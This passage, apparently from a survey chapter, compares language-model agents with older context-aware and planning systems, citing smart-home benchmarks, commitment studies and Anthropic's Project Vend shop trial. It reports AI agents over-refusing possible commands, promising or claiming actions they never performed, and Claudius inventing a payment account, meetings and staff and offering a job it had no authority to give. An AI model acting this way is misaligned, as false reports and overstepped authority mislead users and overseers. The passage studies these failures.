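A designer can also write goals and rules into a language model's instructions, as in the house example, where the goal was to keep people comfortable. A human reader can then see the goal, but nothing in the loop forces the model to act on it. The loop doesn't force the model to keep its commitments either. In the earlier trace, the model told the host that the heating would stay on until 23:35, and it had already made the tool call that ensured this. If it had written, "I'll check on Ruth at eleven," it could not have kept the promise,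 because the harness would not have called the model at eleven.

Tang, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Empty Commitments*, measured how often this happens. They gave models 293 requests such as "Remind me to pay rent tomorrow morning," with different sets of tools. A reply failed if it promised something the agent could not do, claimed the agent had done something it hadn't, or promised something the agent could do but didn't call the necessary tool. With no tools and no information about when they would run, four small models with published weights failed in 45.9% of replies. GPT-6.1 Sol, a much more capable OpenAI model, failed in 4.4%, mostly because it declined or asked a question instead.

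Tang and colleagues then tried three remedies on the small models: telling them when they run and what they can remember, adding firm rules about promises, and using a separate checker that sent bad replies back for rewriting.

| Remedy | Failures with no tools | Failures with a scheduling tool | Change in refusals of possible requests, with the scheduling tool |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 45.9% | 14.8% | – |
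| State the facts | 25.0% | 14.7% | +1.9 points |
| Add firm rules | 5.3% | 10.4% | +8.8 points |
| Check and rewrite | 3.4% | 2.3% | +0.8 points |

The rules worked well when the right answer was always to decline. When the model could have set a reminder, the rules prevented fewer failures and made it refuse more requests it could have carried out. The checker did better, which supports the Dignums' idea of testing results outside the model. But it only corrected the wording of replies and never set the missing reminder. The same checker scored the rewritten replies, which may make this remedy look more effective than it was.

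The exact rates are uncertain. The checker sometimes flagged replies that human annotators considered acceptable, and after allowing for this, Tang and colleagues estimated that the rate reported as 45.9% was at least 31.5%. They also wrote roughly half of the requests from templates, and these produced more failures than requests from real voice-assistant and customer-support collections. GPT-6.1 Sol judged all the models, including itself.

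Even so, the gap between the models is large, and GPT-6.1 Sol had no explicit store of commitments. For many users, a more capable model may be an adequate substitute for such a store. But it does not provide the guarantee that Dignum and Dignum want, because it could still, on rare occasions, promise to check on Ruth and fail to do so, leaving her on the floor.

Developers are also building some of the missing parts. In *From Cognitive Architectures to Language Agents*, Fan and Lan (2026) compared ten older architectures with 42 modern systems and found that the modern ones already had much of the older machinery for memory, recovery from failure and choosing team members. In many cases, their developers seem to have arrived at it independently. Fan and Lan initially identified six combinations of mechanisms that no modern system had, then removed one when they found a system that had it.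 In one of the remaining five, which is close to the Dignums' complaint, an agent keeps an intention until a defined condition makes it reconsider, and its decision then controls the method it uses. No second researcher has checked their classifications. They also credited each mechanism based on the most advanced example they found, so a part may exist in one research system but be absent from most agents in use.

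## Can general knowledge replace hand-built models of context?

The three views of these agents differ on how far a language model's general knowledge, for example about people who fall asleep on sofas, could replace a designer's rules. If Botti is right that the model is a new component in a familiar agent, it should interpret the readings better, but the old difficulties with sensors, device lists and people's intentions should remain. Su's original view suggests that an agent should cope with an unfamiliar house once somebody has described it in words. Dignum and Dignum, and others who think that today's agents lack essential parts, would expect sensible behaviour most of the time, but no guarantee that the agent will recognise an impossible request or keep to a schedule.

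### What sensors leave out

Long before anyone tried language models, some researchers doubted that software could handle context well. Bellotti and Edwards (2001), in *Intelligibility and Accountability*, accepted that a machine can respond to physical conditions by itself, as an aircraft's autopilot does, but doubted that it could handle context that depends on people. A thermometer can measure a room's temperature but not whether the room is too hot, which depends on who is in it, whether they disagree, and whether one of them has just come back from a jog. Asking people to keep the system informed doesn't solve the problem, because they forget.

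Bellotti and Edwards concluded that a context-aware system should defer to its users. To do this, it must be intelligible, meaning that it can show people what it knows, how it knows it and what it is doing about it. They criticised Dey and Abowd's context widgets for making this harder. An application that receives only the word "asleep" from another component can't explain that the evidence was a pressure pad.

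Dourish (2004), in *What We Talk About When We Talk About Context*, questioned the idea of context behind such systems. He identified four assumptions in the usual engineering approach:

- Context is information that software can store.
- A designer can decide in advance what it includes.
- What counts as relevant stays the same from one occasion to the next.
- Context is separate from the activity that takes place within it.

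Dourish rejected all four. Suppose two people are discussing a book without thinking about where they are. Then one says the place is too public and suggests moving. The location has become relevant, although nothing about it has changed. On this account, people produce context together as they act, so not all of it exists beforehand for a sensor to detect.

Using a language model addresses part of this criticism. The designer no longer has to decide which facts will matter, because the model can use a guest's age one evening and ignore it the next. But the designer still decides what the sensors measure and which readings reach the model. If nothing in its input mentions the jog, the model can't take it into account any more than the thermostat can. Its main advantage then is that it can prompt the user for more information.

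### One situation in three notations

*Natural Language based Context Modeling and Reasoning for Ubiquitous Computing* (Xiong, Bian and colleagues, 2023) divides a context-aware system into three layers. One represents the situation, one draws conclusions from it, and one connects the system to its users, sensors and devices. The paper compares building these layers with widgets, with formal ontologies and with plain text given to a language model. The invented examples below all describe the living room at 21:35, while Ruth is on the sofa.

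With widgets, the system stores each reading as a value attached to a thing, and a rule interprets the values:

```
pad(sofa)              pressed since 20:50
motion(living-room)    last movement 21:20
lights(living-room)    100 percent

if pad(sofa) is pressed
and motion(living-room) is at least 15 minutes old
then activity(living-room) = asleep
```

An ontology, like the shared vocabulary behind a KQML message, can also define how kinds of things relate to each other. Developers often write one in the Web Ontology Language, with a companion language for rules. In simplified notation:

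```
every Sofa is a Seat
every Sleeper is a RestingPerson
every RestingPerson needs LowLight

sofa-1 is a Sofa
sofa-1 is in living-room
sofa-1 has been occupied for 45 minutes
living-room has been still for 15 minutes

if a Seat has been occupied for at least 30 minutes
and its room has been still for at least 15 minutes
then the Seat holds a Sleeper
```

A reasoning program draws conclusions from these statements. The sofa is a seat, so the rule applies and the program infers that someone is sleeping on it. A sleeper is a resting person, so somebody there needs low light. If the family buys an armchair with a pressure pad, the designer only has to add that an armchair is a seat and which room it is in for the rule to cover it.

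For a language model, ordinary software turns the same readings into sentences:

```
It is 21:35. Something has been pressing on the living-room sofa since 20:50,
and nothing has moved in the room since 21:20. The ceiling lights are fully on.
Ruth, who is 79, is staying until Sunday.
```

This version contains no rule about sleep or light because the model interprets the text. In the design Xiong, Bian and colleagues propose, the harness that sends this text to the model runs on the household device.

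Formal models of context are easier to trace when something goes wrong, as older knowledge-based systems generally were. A language model can explain its conclusion in words, but nothing ensures that the explanation matches the computation behind the action, so it may not provide the intelligibility that Bellotti and Edwards wanted.

### Vague requests and impossible ones

Early experiments concentrated on requests that older assistants couldn't interpret. In *Sasha*, King, Yu and colleagues (2023) gave a language model goals such as "make it cozy" or "help me sleep better". The system set the available devices or created a routine for later, and people tried it in a hands-on study. Success is hard to measure because there is no single correct way to make a room cosy.

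*SAGE* (Rivkin, Hogan and colleagues, 2023) let a language model choose a sequence of actions, such as looking up the user's preferences, asking a question or operating a device. Prompts helped the model decide what to do next, whether an action had worked and when to stop. SAGE completed 75% of 50 difficult household tasks, compared with 30% for earlier systems. The researchers designed both the system and the tasks, and 50 tasks is a small sample, but the gap is large. Because the earlier systems also used language models and so had their general knowledge, the gap suggests that much of the benefit came from letting the model look things up.

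People also ask for things that a house can't do. *HomeBench* (Li, Guo and colleagues, 2025) tested 13 models on about 17,000 instructions in 100 simulated homes, each with at least 47 devices. Some instructions referred to a device that didn't exist or a function that a device didn't have. In one case, the user asks for the air purifier in the storage room to be set to strong mode, but the room has no air purifier. The model should return an error, but many models wrote a command for the missing device.

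The table gives the percentage of instructions that two OpenAI models handled without a mistake. "With examples" means the prompt included four sample instructions with correct answers.

| Instruction | GPT-4o | GPT-4o with examples | o3-mini with examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| One device, possible | 46.7 | 74.3 | 83.8 |
| One device, impossible | 79.1 | 87.1 | 88.4 |
| Several devices, all possible | 13.9 | 45.7 | 57.5 |
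| Several devices, all impossible | 0.0 | 61.9 | 64.0 |
| Several devices, some of each | 2.1 | 23.4 | 38.5 |

GPT-4o was better at refusing impossible single commands than at carrying out possible ones, partly because it refused too much. For example, it returned an error when asked to set a bedroom light to 50%, apparently because the light was off. A model's overall score can therefore mislead. Impossible single commands make up 39% of the test, so a program that answered every instruction with an error would score 39%. Given no examples, ten of the 13 models scored less than that.

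Impossible requests account for some of the low scores on mixed instructions, but much of the failure comes from small errors adding up. These instructions contain about six operations on average, and a single mistake fails the whole instruction. An agent that gets each operation right 85% of the time, independently of the others, will get all six right only 38% of the time. That is almost exactly the result for o3-mini, which got about 86% of individual operations right.

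Li and colleagues attribute about a third of GPT-4o's errors to answers in the wrong format, such as quotation marks around the name of a heating mode. A more forgiving test harness could accept many of these. Other mistakes were more serious. For example, when asked to lower a media player's volume by 3 percent from 28, GPT-4o set it to 20.

### The device list is still hand-built

The models in these tests receive text much less like ordinary prose than the sentences about Ruth. *What Breaks Under Pruning in Smart Homes, and When?* (2026) reproduces a HomeBench prompt that describes the home room by room. A light in the master bedroom, for example, has a state, a colour and a brightness of 65 on a scale from 0 to 100. The prompt also lists the commands the model may use. Somebody has to register each device, say which room it is in and describe what it can do. General knowledge replaces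 the rule that interprets the readings, but it doesn't include the fact that this particular storage room has no air purifier.

The full list takes more than 3,000 tokens, but an instruction usually concerns only a few devices, so Li and colleagues tried retrieving only the descriptions of rooms that seemed relevant. With this method, one of the models they tested became better at rejecting impossible commands but worse at carrying out possible ones. The retrieval step often picked the wrong room. For single-device instructions, the text it supplied lacked the necessary device state in about 74% of the cases they analysed. If a lamp is missing from that text, the model will reasonably treat it as nonexistent. The program that selects the text is therefore also a model of context, and its mistakes look like the language model's.

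*SimuHome* (Seo, Yang and colleagues, 2025) uses Matter, an industry standard for how home devices communicate, rather than its own device descriptions. Matter serves part of the purpose of Dey and Abowd's widgets, since it lets software treat different lamps in much the same way. People still had to agree on the standard, and every manufacturer has to follow it.

### What newer models still get wrong

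Newer models do better than those tested in HomeBench, which date from 2024 and early 2025. *SMH-Bench* (2026), from researchers at the appliance maker Midea and several universities, tested 13 newer models on 1,100 tasks. The best, Gemini 3.1 Pro, completed 85.2% when it could query the simulated home and 83.5% when it received a summary of the whole home at the start. Vague requests were no longer the main weakness. Claude Sonnet 4.6 handled 61.3% of them from the summary alone and 91.3% when it could check the devices and decide whether to ask a question. The difference supports Dourish's emphasis on interaction and suggests that some earlier failures occurred because models had no chance to investigate before answering.

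Larger homes remained harder even with the summary. Gemini 3.1 Pro's success rate fell from 95.3% in small flats with five or six devices to 83.8% in a home with 135. The rate for Qwen3.5-9B, a much smaller model, fell from 73.3% to 46.7%. If general knowledge were enough, adding more lamps and fans shouldn't matter so much, because what a lamp is doesn't change between homes. The difficulty is keeping track of which lamp is where and which ones the request excludes.

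Scheduling was the weakest category, and no model completed more than 70.7% of these tasks. SimuHome found the same weakness when it tested 18 agents in a simulator where temperature, humidity, light and air quality change over time. To turn on the kitchen light when the dishwasher finishes, an agent has to read the remaining time, work out when the cycle will end and schedule the light for that time. Half of SimuHome's 600 tasks are impossible, because the device doesn't exist, it is already running at its maximum, or the times in the request contradict each other.

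Like real systems, SimuHome confirms that it has registered a scheduled command but sends the agent no error if the command later fails. Ruth's host might receive a message at 21:35 that the heating will come back on at six, then find a cold room in the morning. Different harnesses and further training didn't solve the scheduling problem. GPT-5.1, which generates long reasoning before it answers, did much better but took three to five times as long.

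All these tests give the model its information as text. *OmniSmartHome* (Jung, Yoo and colleagues, 2026) instead pairs 1,632 spoken requests with pictures or video of the room and a recording that preserves the direction of sounds. The user might name the air conditioner in their father's room, point and say "that", mention a humming noise, refer to something on their right, or say "my room", which requires the system to recognise the speaker. Sixteen models that accept sound and images did well when the user named the device. They did much worse when they had to identify it from a gesture, a sound, a position or the speaker's identity, and fell clearly short of human performance.

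To narrow the gap, Jung and colleagues added separate programs for tasks such as estimating where a person is pointing, finding the source of a sound and recognising faces. They also used training examples to build a stored guide to which program to use next. These additions generally improved results for the six models they tried. This is good evidence for the familiar-agents view, because they remedied weak perception by putting specialised components back between the sensors and the reasoning.

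### An agent that decides whether to help

Ruth didn't ask anyone to dim the lights. The tests so far mostly begin with a request, but much of the original promise of context-aware computing was that a system would act without one. Yang, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *ContextAgent*, built a proactive agent of this kind for people who wear smart glasses and earphones. Its operation has five steps:

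1. One model turns the video from the glasses into a written description, and a speech recogniser turns the audio into text. The system adds notifications from the user's phone.
2. It adds the user's "persona", meaning what it has on record about their identity, preferences and past behaviour.
3. A language model writes some reasoning and gives the situation a score from 1 (no help needed) to 5 (help strongly needed).
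4. If the score is below 3, the agent stays silent. Otherwise, the model plans a series of tool calls.
5. The harness runs the tools, and the model uses the results to write a message for the user.

For example, if the wearer reaches a bus stop just after the bus has left, the agent can look up their position, the time and the next bus, and consider whether to suggest a taxi. Without guidance, the vision model that describes the video might report only that somebody is sitting on the floor tying a shoe. When given examples of which details matter, it also mentioned the gym and its equipment, which reveal more about what the person is about to do.

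Yang and colleagues trained fairly small models for this task, using reasoning that Claude 3.7 Sonnet had produced. To test the models, they created a benchmark of 1,000 situations from nine areas of daily life, with 20 tools. Annotators wrote 200 situations from their own experience and scored how much help each one called for. Language models then generated more, which the annotators checked. Of the 1,000 situations, 300 have video or audio, some of it stock footage, and the rest are text descriptions.

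The table shows the results with Llama-3.1-8B, a small model from Meta. All figures are percentages of the situations tested.

| Method | Right decision | Silent when help was needed | Interrupted needlessly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Instructions from an earlier proactive agent | 67.6 | 1.7 | 30.6 |
| Examples of situations | 74.2 | 22.4 | 3.3 |
| Examples with reasoning | 69.9 | 27.8 | 2.3 |
| Examples with personas | 74.2 | 24.2 | 1.5 |
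| Examples with reasoning and personas | 75.7 | 22.9 | 1.2 |
| Training on situations alone | 81.3 | 6.8 | 11.7 |
| ContextAgent | 87.4 | 3.0 | 9.5 |

ContextAgent made the most correct decisions, 6.1 percentage points ahead of the best alternative. Yang and colleagues claim a gain of up to 8.5% in their summary, but their main table doesn't support that figure. The advantage also depends on the underlying model, and was 2.7 points with Qwen2.5-7B. They also trained the agent on six areas of life and tested it on three others, where it was correct up to 90.9% of the time. This suggests that general knowledge may carry over to new areas, though the same process generated the data for all nine.

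The agent was better at deciding to help than at helping correctly. It got every detail of its tool calls right in only 44.8% of scored cases, compared with 40.5% for the best alternative. For example, when a traveller has just missed a bus, the agent might promptly offer a timetable, but for the wrong stop.

The personas were the most useful information. When Yang and colleagues removed them from both training and testing, the share of correct decisions fell from 87.4% to 80.6%, and from 83% to 72% on the subset with raw recordings. This fits Bellotti and Edwards's argument that the right action depends on the person. It also shows that a system can use personal information when somebody supplies it. The benchmark can't show whether the system could work out what a real person wants, because its correct answers are the annotators' judgements, and the person wearing the glasses might disagree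 with them.

### Interrupting and staying silent

A proactive agent can err by interrupting when nobody wants help or by staying silent when somebody needs it. Older systems had the same problem. Brown and Randell (2004), in *Building a Context Sensitive Telephone*, considered a mobile phone designed to detect when it should not ring. They expected it to make both mistakes, ringing in the middle of a film or not ringing for an urgent call.

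Which mistake matters more depends on the situation. Let $p$ be the probability that the person needs help, $c_s$ the cost of staying silent when they do, and $c_i$ the cost of a needless interruption. If timely help avoids the first cost, and an interruption costs nothing when the person wants it, the agent should speak when

$$p > \frac{c_i}{c_i + c_s}$$

If staying silent when somebody needs help is nine times as bad as interrupting when nobody does, the agent should speak whenever the chance that somebody needs help exceeds 10%. If the two mistakes are equally bad, it should speak only when that chance exceeds 50%. An agent that suspects Ruth has fallen should therefore speak up on much weaker evidence than one that suspects she would like a blanket.

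The ranking in the table also depends on how bad each kind of error is. ContextAgent missed fewer needs than the method that used examples with reasoning and personas, but it interrupted needlessly more often. It is the better choice unless a needless interruption is more than about 2.4 times as bad as a missed need, as some users might feel about weather reminders. The method that interrupted needlessly 30.6% of the time would be the best if a missed need were more than about 16 times as bad as a needless interruption, which is plausible when the need is help after a fall. But people might switch off an agent that interrupts so often, and it would then miss every need.

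The benchmark probably also understates how often the agent would interrupt people in daily life. Suppose the agent assesses the situation every five minutes for 16 hours, or 192 times a day, and the user almost never needs anything. At ContextAgent's rate of 9.5%, it would interrupt needlessly about 18 times a day. The true number could be higher, because 9.5% is a share of all the situations tested, including those in which help was appropriate, or lower, because many moments in a day are obviously uneventful. Measuring it would require a trial with people going about their lives.

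### Assistants that people already own

Amazon and Google have added language models to their household assistants, in Alexa+ and Gemini for Home. The experiments above help explain how such an upgrade could make simple commands less reliable, though they tested models in research software rather than in these products.

An older assistant matches "turn on the kitchen light" to a command that its designers prepared. King and colleagues observed in 2023 that home assistants work best with direct commands or routines programmed in advance. A language model instead has to write out the right device, action and value each time. In SMH-Bench, the best score for single-purpose commands was 95.3%. At that rate, a household giving 20 such commands a day would see about one failure daily. The comparison is somewhat unfair to the model, because the test includes colloquial and garbled wording that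 an older assistant could also misunderstand. But somebody who always uses the same plain words gains little from the model's flexibility and may still lose some reliability.

Users may also have to wait longer. Seo and colleagues consider the extra reasoning time of GPT-5.1 impractical for use in a home, although it improved the results. People will tolerate a pause while an assistant plans a week's heating, but probably not before a light comes on. A company could keep the older method for plain commands and call the model only when a request doesn't match any of them. This would preserve the speed and predictability of the old system, but the company would have to maintain two systems and decide which one should answer.

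In September 2026, commercial products were still some way from noticing what a person needs. Jung and colleagues described assistants such as Alexa as largely centred on explicit spoken commands. That design does not cover requests that depend on a pointing finger or a humming noise, even if the underlying model has general knowledge about gestures and sounds.

### The cost of being observed

An agent that notices needs without being asked has to observe people most of the time. Bellotti and Edwards were already worried about this in 2001. They describe a system at Apple that played a sound whenever somebody opened a shared folder on another person's computer. The owners had chosen to share those folders, but some were disturbed to learn from the sound how often strangers looked inside, and a few felt invaded.

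ContextAgent collects much more than that. The glasses and earphones record whatever the wearer sees and hears, including other people who haven't agreed to it. The system also needs a record of the wearer's habits, and the experiment without personas shows how much less accurate it would be without one. In the house, a note that Ruth is 79 and likes a light left on helps the agent look after her. A log of when she slept, got up and went to the bathroom could help too, but she might not want her host to read it.

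Processing the data at home is a partial answer. The recordings then don't have to go to a company's servers, and the system could delete the video once it has a written description. Recent results suggest that this doesn't require an enormous model. ContextAgent's trained models have 7 or 8 billion weights and performed about as well as much larger models given only examples in the prompt. Li and colleagues trained a model with 7 billion weights on HomeBench, and it outperformed GPT-4o with examples in the prompt on every kind of instruction. It also worked with two devices that weren't in its training data.

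Small models perform worse without such training. In SMH-Bench, Qwen3.5-9B completed 64.3% of tasks when it could query the home, about 21 percentage points below Gemini 3.1 Pro. A family that wants privacy may therefore have to accept more mistakes or depend on someone training a model for homes like theirs. That training brings back some of the preparation that general knowledge was supposed to remove, although one trained model could serve many homes.

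Even with local processing, the agent has to tell another company where the user is when it looks up a bus or books a taxi. Local processing also doesn't protect the people in a house from one another. For that, they would need to know what the system records and be able to stop it, which is close to what Bellotti and Edwards asked for.

### What would settle the question

A convincing test would put different systems into ordinary homes for several months, with the same sensors and devices. One group of homes would run rules written by an experienced designer. Another would use a language model with a plain description of the house, and a third would combine the model with explicit rules for safety and scheduling. The researchers would record how many hours each system took to set up and maintain. They would count how often people corrected it, as Mozer did, and also how often it interrupted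 needlessly or failed to help. They would have to ask the occupants about the failures to help, because corrections don't reveal them.

The test should include changes that nobody prepared for, such as a guest staying for three nights, the family moving the sofa, or somebody replacing a lamp with a different model. It should also include impossible requests, and situations where the only good action is to ask because the right response depends on something no sensor can detect.

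If the language model handled these changes with little extra work, while the rules needed constant repair, that would strongly support Su's original claim. If the model did so only after people had added device lists, perception programs and records of each person's habits, Botti's description would fit better. The Dignums' concern would stand if the combined system avoided serious failures that the model alone continued to make. So far, the smart-home benchmarks support replacing many of the rules that interpret a situation with general knowledge, but not replacing the inventory of the house, the sensors or the knowledge of a particular person.

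## Can these agents plan, remember and keep to a goal?

The smart-home models did worst at scheduling, which requires an agent to work out a series of steps, remember facts it learned earlier and keep to the same goal until the scheduled time. In Botti's view, a language-model agent should do this best when developers connect it to the planning programs and databases that older agents used. Su would expect a model to plan well in unfamiliar settings by reasoning in words, though he now thinks it will remember little from one job to the next. Dignum and Dignum would expect an agent to make sensible plans most of the time, but without any guarantee that a particular plan will work, and they would expect it sometimes to replace its goal with an easier one.

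### Planning as search

Classical planning treats the world as a series of states, each a list of the facts that hold at one moment. An action has preconditions, which must hold before it can happen, and effects, which are the facts it changes. A planner receives the starting state, the goal and the available actions, and searches for a sequence of actions that leads from the starting state to the goal.

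Suppose that the house has a small robot, and the host wants it to take Ruth a blanket. In simplified notation:

```
start:  robot in bedroom, blanket in bedroom, gripper empty,
        bedroom next to living-room
goal:   blanket in living-room

pick-up(thing, room)
  needs:    robot in room, thing in room, gripper empty
  changes:  robot holds thing, thing no longer in room

move(room-1, room-2)
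  needs:    robot in room-1, room-1 next to room-2
  changes:  robot in room-2, no longer in room-1

put-down(thing, room)
  needs:    robot in room, robot holds thing
  changes:  thing in room, gripper empty
```

The search might run like this:

1. At the start, the robot can pick up the blanket or move to the living room. The planner works out the state that each action would produce.
2. If the robot has moved without the blanket, it can only go back, so the planner abandons that route. If it has picked up the blanket, it can put it down again, which gains nothing, or carry it to the living room.
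3. In the living room with the blanket, the robot can put it down, which achieves the goal.

The plan is therefore to pick up the blanket, move, and put it down. This problem has only six possible states. With twenty objects and six rooms, it would have about 95 quadrillion. Practical planners therefore estimate how far each state is from the goal and explore the promising ones first.

A planner is sound if every plan it returns is valid, and complete if it finds a plan whenever one exists. With enough time and memory, a complete planner can also show that a problem like this one has no solution, because it runs out of states to try. That would be useful when somebody asks for an air purifier that the storage room doesn't have. But both guarantees apply only to the problem as described to the planner. If the host has put the blanket in the wash without updating the description, the robot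 will follow a valid plan and won't find the blanket.

A language model offers neither guarantee. It might write "move to the living room, then put down the blanket", which reads well but leaves out picking up the blanket.

### How the planning results changed

Researchers usually write such problems in the Planning Domain Definition Language (PDDL). Karthik Valmeekam, Subbarao Kambhampati and colleagues were prominent among those who found that language models could not reliably solve even simple planning problems. *PlanBench*, a widely used test, includes a puzzle called Blocksworld, in which the planner rearranges stacks of blocks. These problems have at most five blocks and need at most 16 steps. Some early models failed every problem when researchers disguised the names of the objects and actions.

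Models from 2024 were still far behind conventional planners. *An Extensive Evaluation of PDDL Capabilities in off-the-shelf LLMs* (2025) tested the models on 160 planning problems. The best model, Gemini 1.5 Pro, produced a valid plan for 16.87% of them, compared with 86.25% for a conventional planner.

In *Frontier Large Language Models Rival State-of-the-Art Planners*, Corrêa, Pereira and Seipp (2025) found that this had changed. They generated 360 new problems in eight domains from a 2023 planning competition, including Blocksworld problems with up to 477 blocks. The models had no tools, and each received the formal description, two solved examples from other domains and a list of common pitfalls. The program VAL checked every plan. The conventional planners had 30 minutes and eight gibibytes of memory per problem.

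The researchers then replaced every name, such as "drive" or "truck", with a random string. This makes no difference to a conventional planner, which never uses the meaning of a name.

| System | Solved with ordinary names, of 360 | Solved with disguised names, of 360 |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 0 | 0 |
| GPT-4.1 | 20 | 0 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 157 | 93 |
| GPT-5 | 205 | 152 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 233 | 203 |
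| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 245 | 231 |
| LAMA, a standard planner | 204 | 204 |
| Scorpion Maidu, a 2023 competition winner | 234 | 234 |

The claim that language models cannot plan is therefore out of date. Gemini 3.1 Pro's lead over the best planner, Scorpion Maidu, is less secure, because it depends on two of the eight domains, Childsnack and Spanner, whose repetitive patterns of action suit the models. On the other six, Scorpion Maidu solved 181 problems and Gemini 156. In Rovers, Gemini solved only 16 of 45, while Scorpion Maidu solved 31.

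Disguising the names tests whether a model reasons about the structure of a problem or relies on familiar words. GPT-5 solved about a quarter fewer problems when the names were disguised, so the words clearly helped it. Gemini 3.1 Pro solved only 14 fewer. Its written reasoning showed that it often recognised the original puzzle in four of the domains, and it may have seen similar problems in training. But it solved seven fewer problems in those four domains and seven fewer in the four where it never recognised the puzzle, so recognition probably doesn't explain most of its success.

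This is good evidence for Su's claim that a model can reason through an unfamiliar problem from the information supplied. It is weaker evidence about planning in a real house, where nobody supplies a complete list of actions and their effects. The experiment also accepted any valid plan, however long. According to Corrêa and colleagues, conventional planners keep a decisive advantage at finding the shortest one. They also need far fewer computing resources, typically solving a problem in seconds on a single processor core, whereas DeepSeek-R1 needs over 1,000 gibibytes of specialised memory.

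### A model proposes and a program checks

Finding a plan may take an enormous search, but checking one is easy. A checker only has to go through the steps once, so even GPT-5's longest valid plan, with 1,729 steps, takes very little time to verify. Developers can therefore let a model propose plans and have a separate program decide which ones to accept:

1. The model reads the problem and writes a plan.
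2. The checker begins with the starting state. It tests the first action's preconditions, applies its effects and goes on to the next action.
3. If a precondition fails, or the last state doesn't meet the goal, the harness returns the error to the model and asks for another plan.
4. If the plan passes, the agent carries it out. After a set number of failures, the agent stops and tells the user.

For the faulty blanket plan, the checker would accept the move and reject the next step because the robot isn't holding anything. The model could then add the missing step. Corrêa and colleagues used a simpler version, which discarded any plan that failed. The Dignums' proposal to check a flight before booking it follows the same principle.

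The checker ensures that accepted plans are valid, but the combined system may still fail to solve a solvable problem because the model may keep proposing bad plans. The checker also can't enforce a condition that is missing from the formal description of the problem. If the host asks for the blanket "without waking her" and the model omits that condition when translating the request into PDDL, the checker will approve a plan in which the robot vacuums on its way to the sofa.

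### What it means to tell an agent something

An agent that works for weeks has to update the facts behind its plan, or the plan stops being useful. Bădică and colleagues argue that language models differ fundamentally from older knowledge-based systems in this respect. Those systems had two basic operations, Tell and Ask. Suppose a system has a rule that people should take an umbrella when rain is forecast. A user tells it that rain is forecast for Craiova today, then asks whether to take an umbrella. The system combines the stored fact with the rule and answers yes.

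Such a system can also resolve contradictions and revise related beliefs when someone tells it something. If the host first says that Ruth will leave on Sunday and later says Tuesday, a suitably designed system replaces the date. A rule that heats the guest room until the guest leaves will then apply for two more days.

A language model has no equivalent of Tell, since a fact in its input doesn't change its weights. When asked a question, the model predicts a plausible answer, whereas a knowledge-based system derives one from its facts. So the model's answer may contradict the new date even when that date is in its input.

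This argument is correct about the model but only partly correct about the agent, because the harness can save Ruth's new departure date in a database tonight and put it in the model's input tomorrow. In that sense, the agent can retain what a user tells it. But the agent has to save the fact correctly and retrieve it at the right moment, and the model then has to use it. If any of these steps fails, the result is much the same as if the user had never mentioned it.

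Developers also have to stop the store from growing indefinitely. Molinari and Ciravegna describe systems that merge similar memories, overwrite the oldest ones or delete memories after a time limit. Overwriting the oldest might remove the note that Ruth likes a light left on, because the host saved it on her first day. If nothing removes old notes, the store may contain both departure dates. Retrieval that favours recent memories would help the agent choose Tuesday, but it would also make it harder to find an old household rule that still applies.

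### A shop run by Claude

In 2025, Anthropic and the AI safety evaluation company Andon Labs let Claudius, an agent running on Claude Sonnet 3.7, manage a small shop in Anthropic's San Francisco office. The shop consisted of a refrigerator, some baskets and an iPad for payment. Willison's *Project Vend* quotes part of the agent's instructions, which said that it owned a vending machine, had to make a profit and would go bankrupt if its balance fell below $0.

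Claudius chose the stock, set the prices and answered customers on Slack, the company's messaging service. It could search the web and request physical work by email from Andon Labs, whose staff restocked the shelves and acted as the wholesaler. Because the shop's full history would not fit in its context window, Claudius had tools for keeping notes on things like its balance and expected cash flow.

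Claudius did some of this competently. It quickly found two suppliers when a customer asked for a Dutch brand of chocolate milk, and it refused orders for sensitive items. But the business lost money, and Anthropic concluded that it would not hire Claudius.

Some of the losses came from poor commercial judgement. A customer offered $100 for six cans of a Scottish soft drink that cost $15 online, and Claudius replied that it would bear the request in mind. After an employee jokingly asked for a tungsten cube, Claudius began stocking metal cubes and quoted prices without checking what the cubes cost. Selling them at a loss caused the steepest fall in the shop's value. For a time, Claudius also told customers to send payments to an account it had invented.

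The discounts show more about how well Claudius kept to its goal. Customers talked it into giving them discount codes and sometimes free goods. One customer pointed out that an employee discount made little sense when 99% of the customers were employees. Claudius agreed and announced a plan to eliminate discount codes, but was offering them again within days. A belief-desire-intention agent would have stored that decision as an intention and kept it until a defined condition changed, whereas Claudius's plan existed only as text.

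Anthropic suspects that training the model to be helpful made it too willing to grant requests. If so, a tendency learned in training often overrode the goal in its instructions when a customer asked nicely. This supports the Dignums' concern about goals that nothing in the system enforces.

On 31 March, Claudius described a conversation about restocking with a nonexistent Andon Labs employee named Sarah. It later claimed to have signed a contract in person at the address of the cartoon family the Simpsons, and promised to wear a blue blazer and a red tie while delivering products. When employees objected that it couldn't wear clothes, it tried to send many emails to Anthropic's security staff.

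Claudius's notes then recorded a meeting with security that never took place. According to the notes, Claudius learned there that somebody had, as an April Fool's joke, modified it to believe it was a person. It gave this explanation to the staff and returned to normal. Anthropic doesn't know what caused the episode or why it ended. Stored memory can make this kind of error last longer, because the model may later read its own invention as a record of a real event.

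### New tools and a manager

Anthropic's *Project Vend* (December 2025) describes the trial's second phase. Claudius now ran on Claude Sonnet 4.0 and later 4.5, with revised instructions. It had a customer database, a web browser and a way to set reminders. It could collect payment before ordering, and the inventory system always showed what Claudius had paid for each item. The business expanded to New York and London, and loss-making weeks largely disappeared.

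Anthropic also gave Claudius a manager, an agent called Seymour Cash, to set targets and control its finances. The number of discounts fell by about 80% and the number of free items by half. But Cash approved lenient treatment of customers about eight times as often as it refused. Refunds tripled and store credits doubled, and both gave up the full revenue from a sale. On some nights the two agents exchanged messages about "eternal transcendence" until morning.

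Anthropic thinks the shop may have started making money in spite of its manager, Cash. Cash ran on the same underlying model as Claudius and shared many of its weaknesses, so it tended to make the same mistakes as the agent it was checking. That makes it a poor example of a model proposing and a separate program checking. The displayed purchase price was a more useful check because it came from a record.

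According to Anthropic, making Claudius follow procedures was one of the most effective changes. Before answering a request for a new product, Claudius had to research the price and delivery time. Its prices rose and its delivery estimates lengthened, but both became more realistic. This fits Botti's view, because people had again written down what to do in a recurring situation, much as they did for a plan library.

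The trial can't show how much each change contributed, because Anthropic altered the model, tools and instructions over the same months, and employees grew tired of asking for discounts. The agents still needed people to step in when they made mistakes. They were ready to sign a contract fixing the price of onions months in advance, until an employee told them that a 1958 US law forbids it. Claudius offered somebody a job as a security officer, though it had no authority to hire, and the pay of $10 an hour was below California's minimum wage. During a vote on the manager's name, it announced that a member of staff had become the real chief executive.

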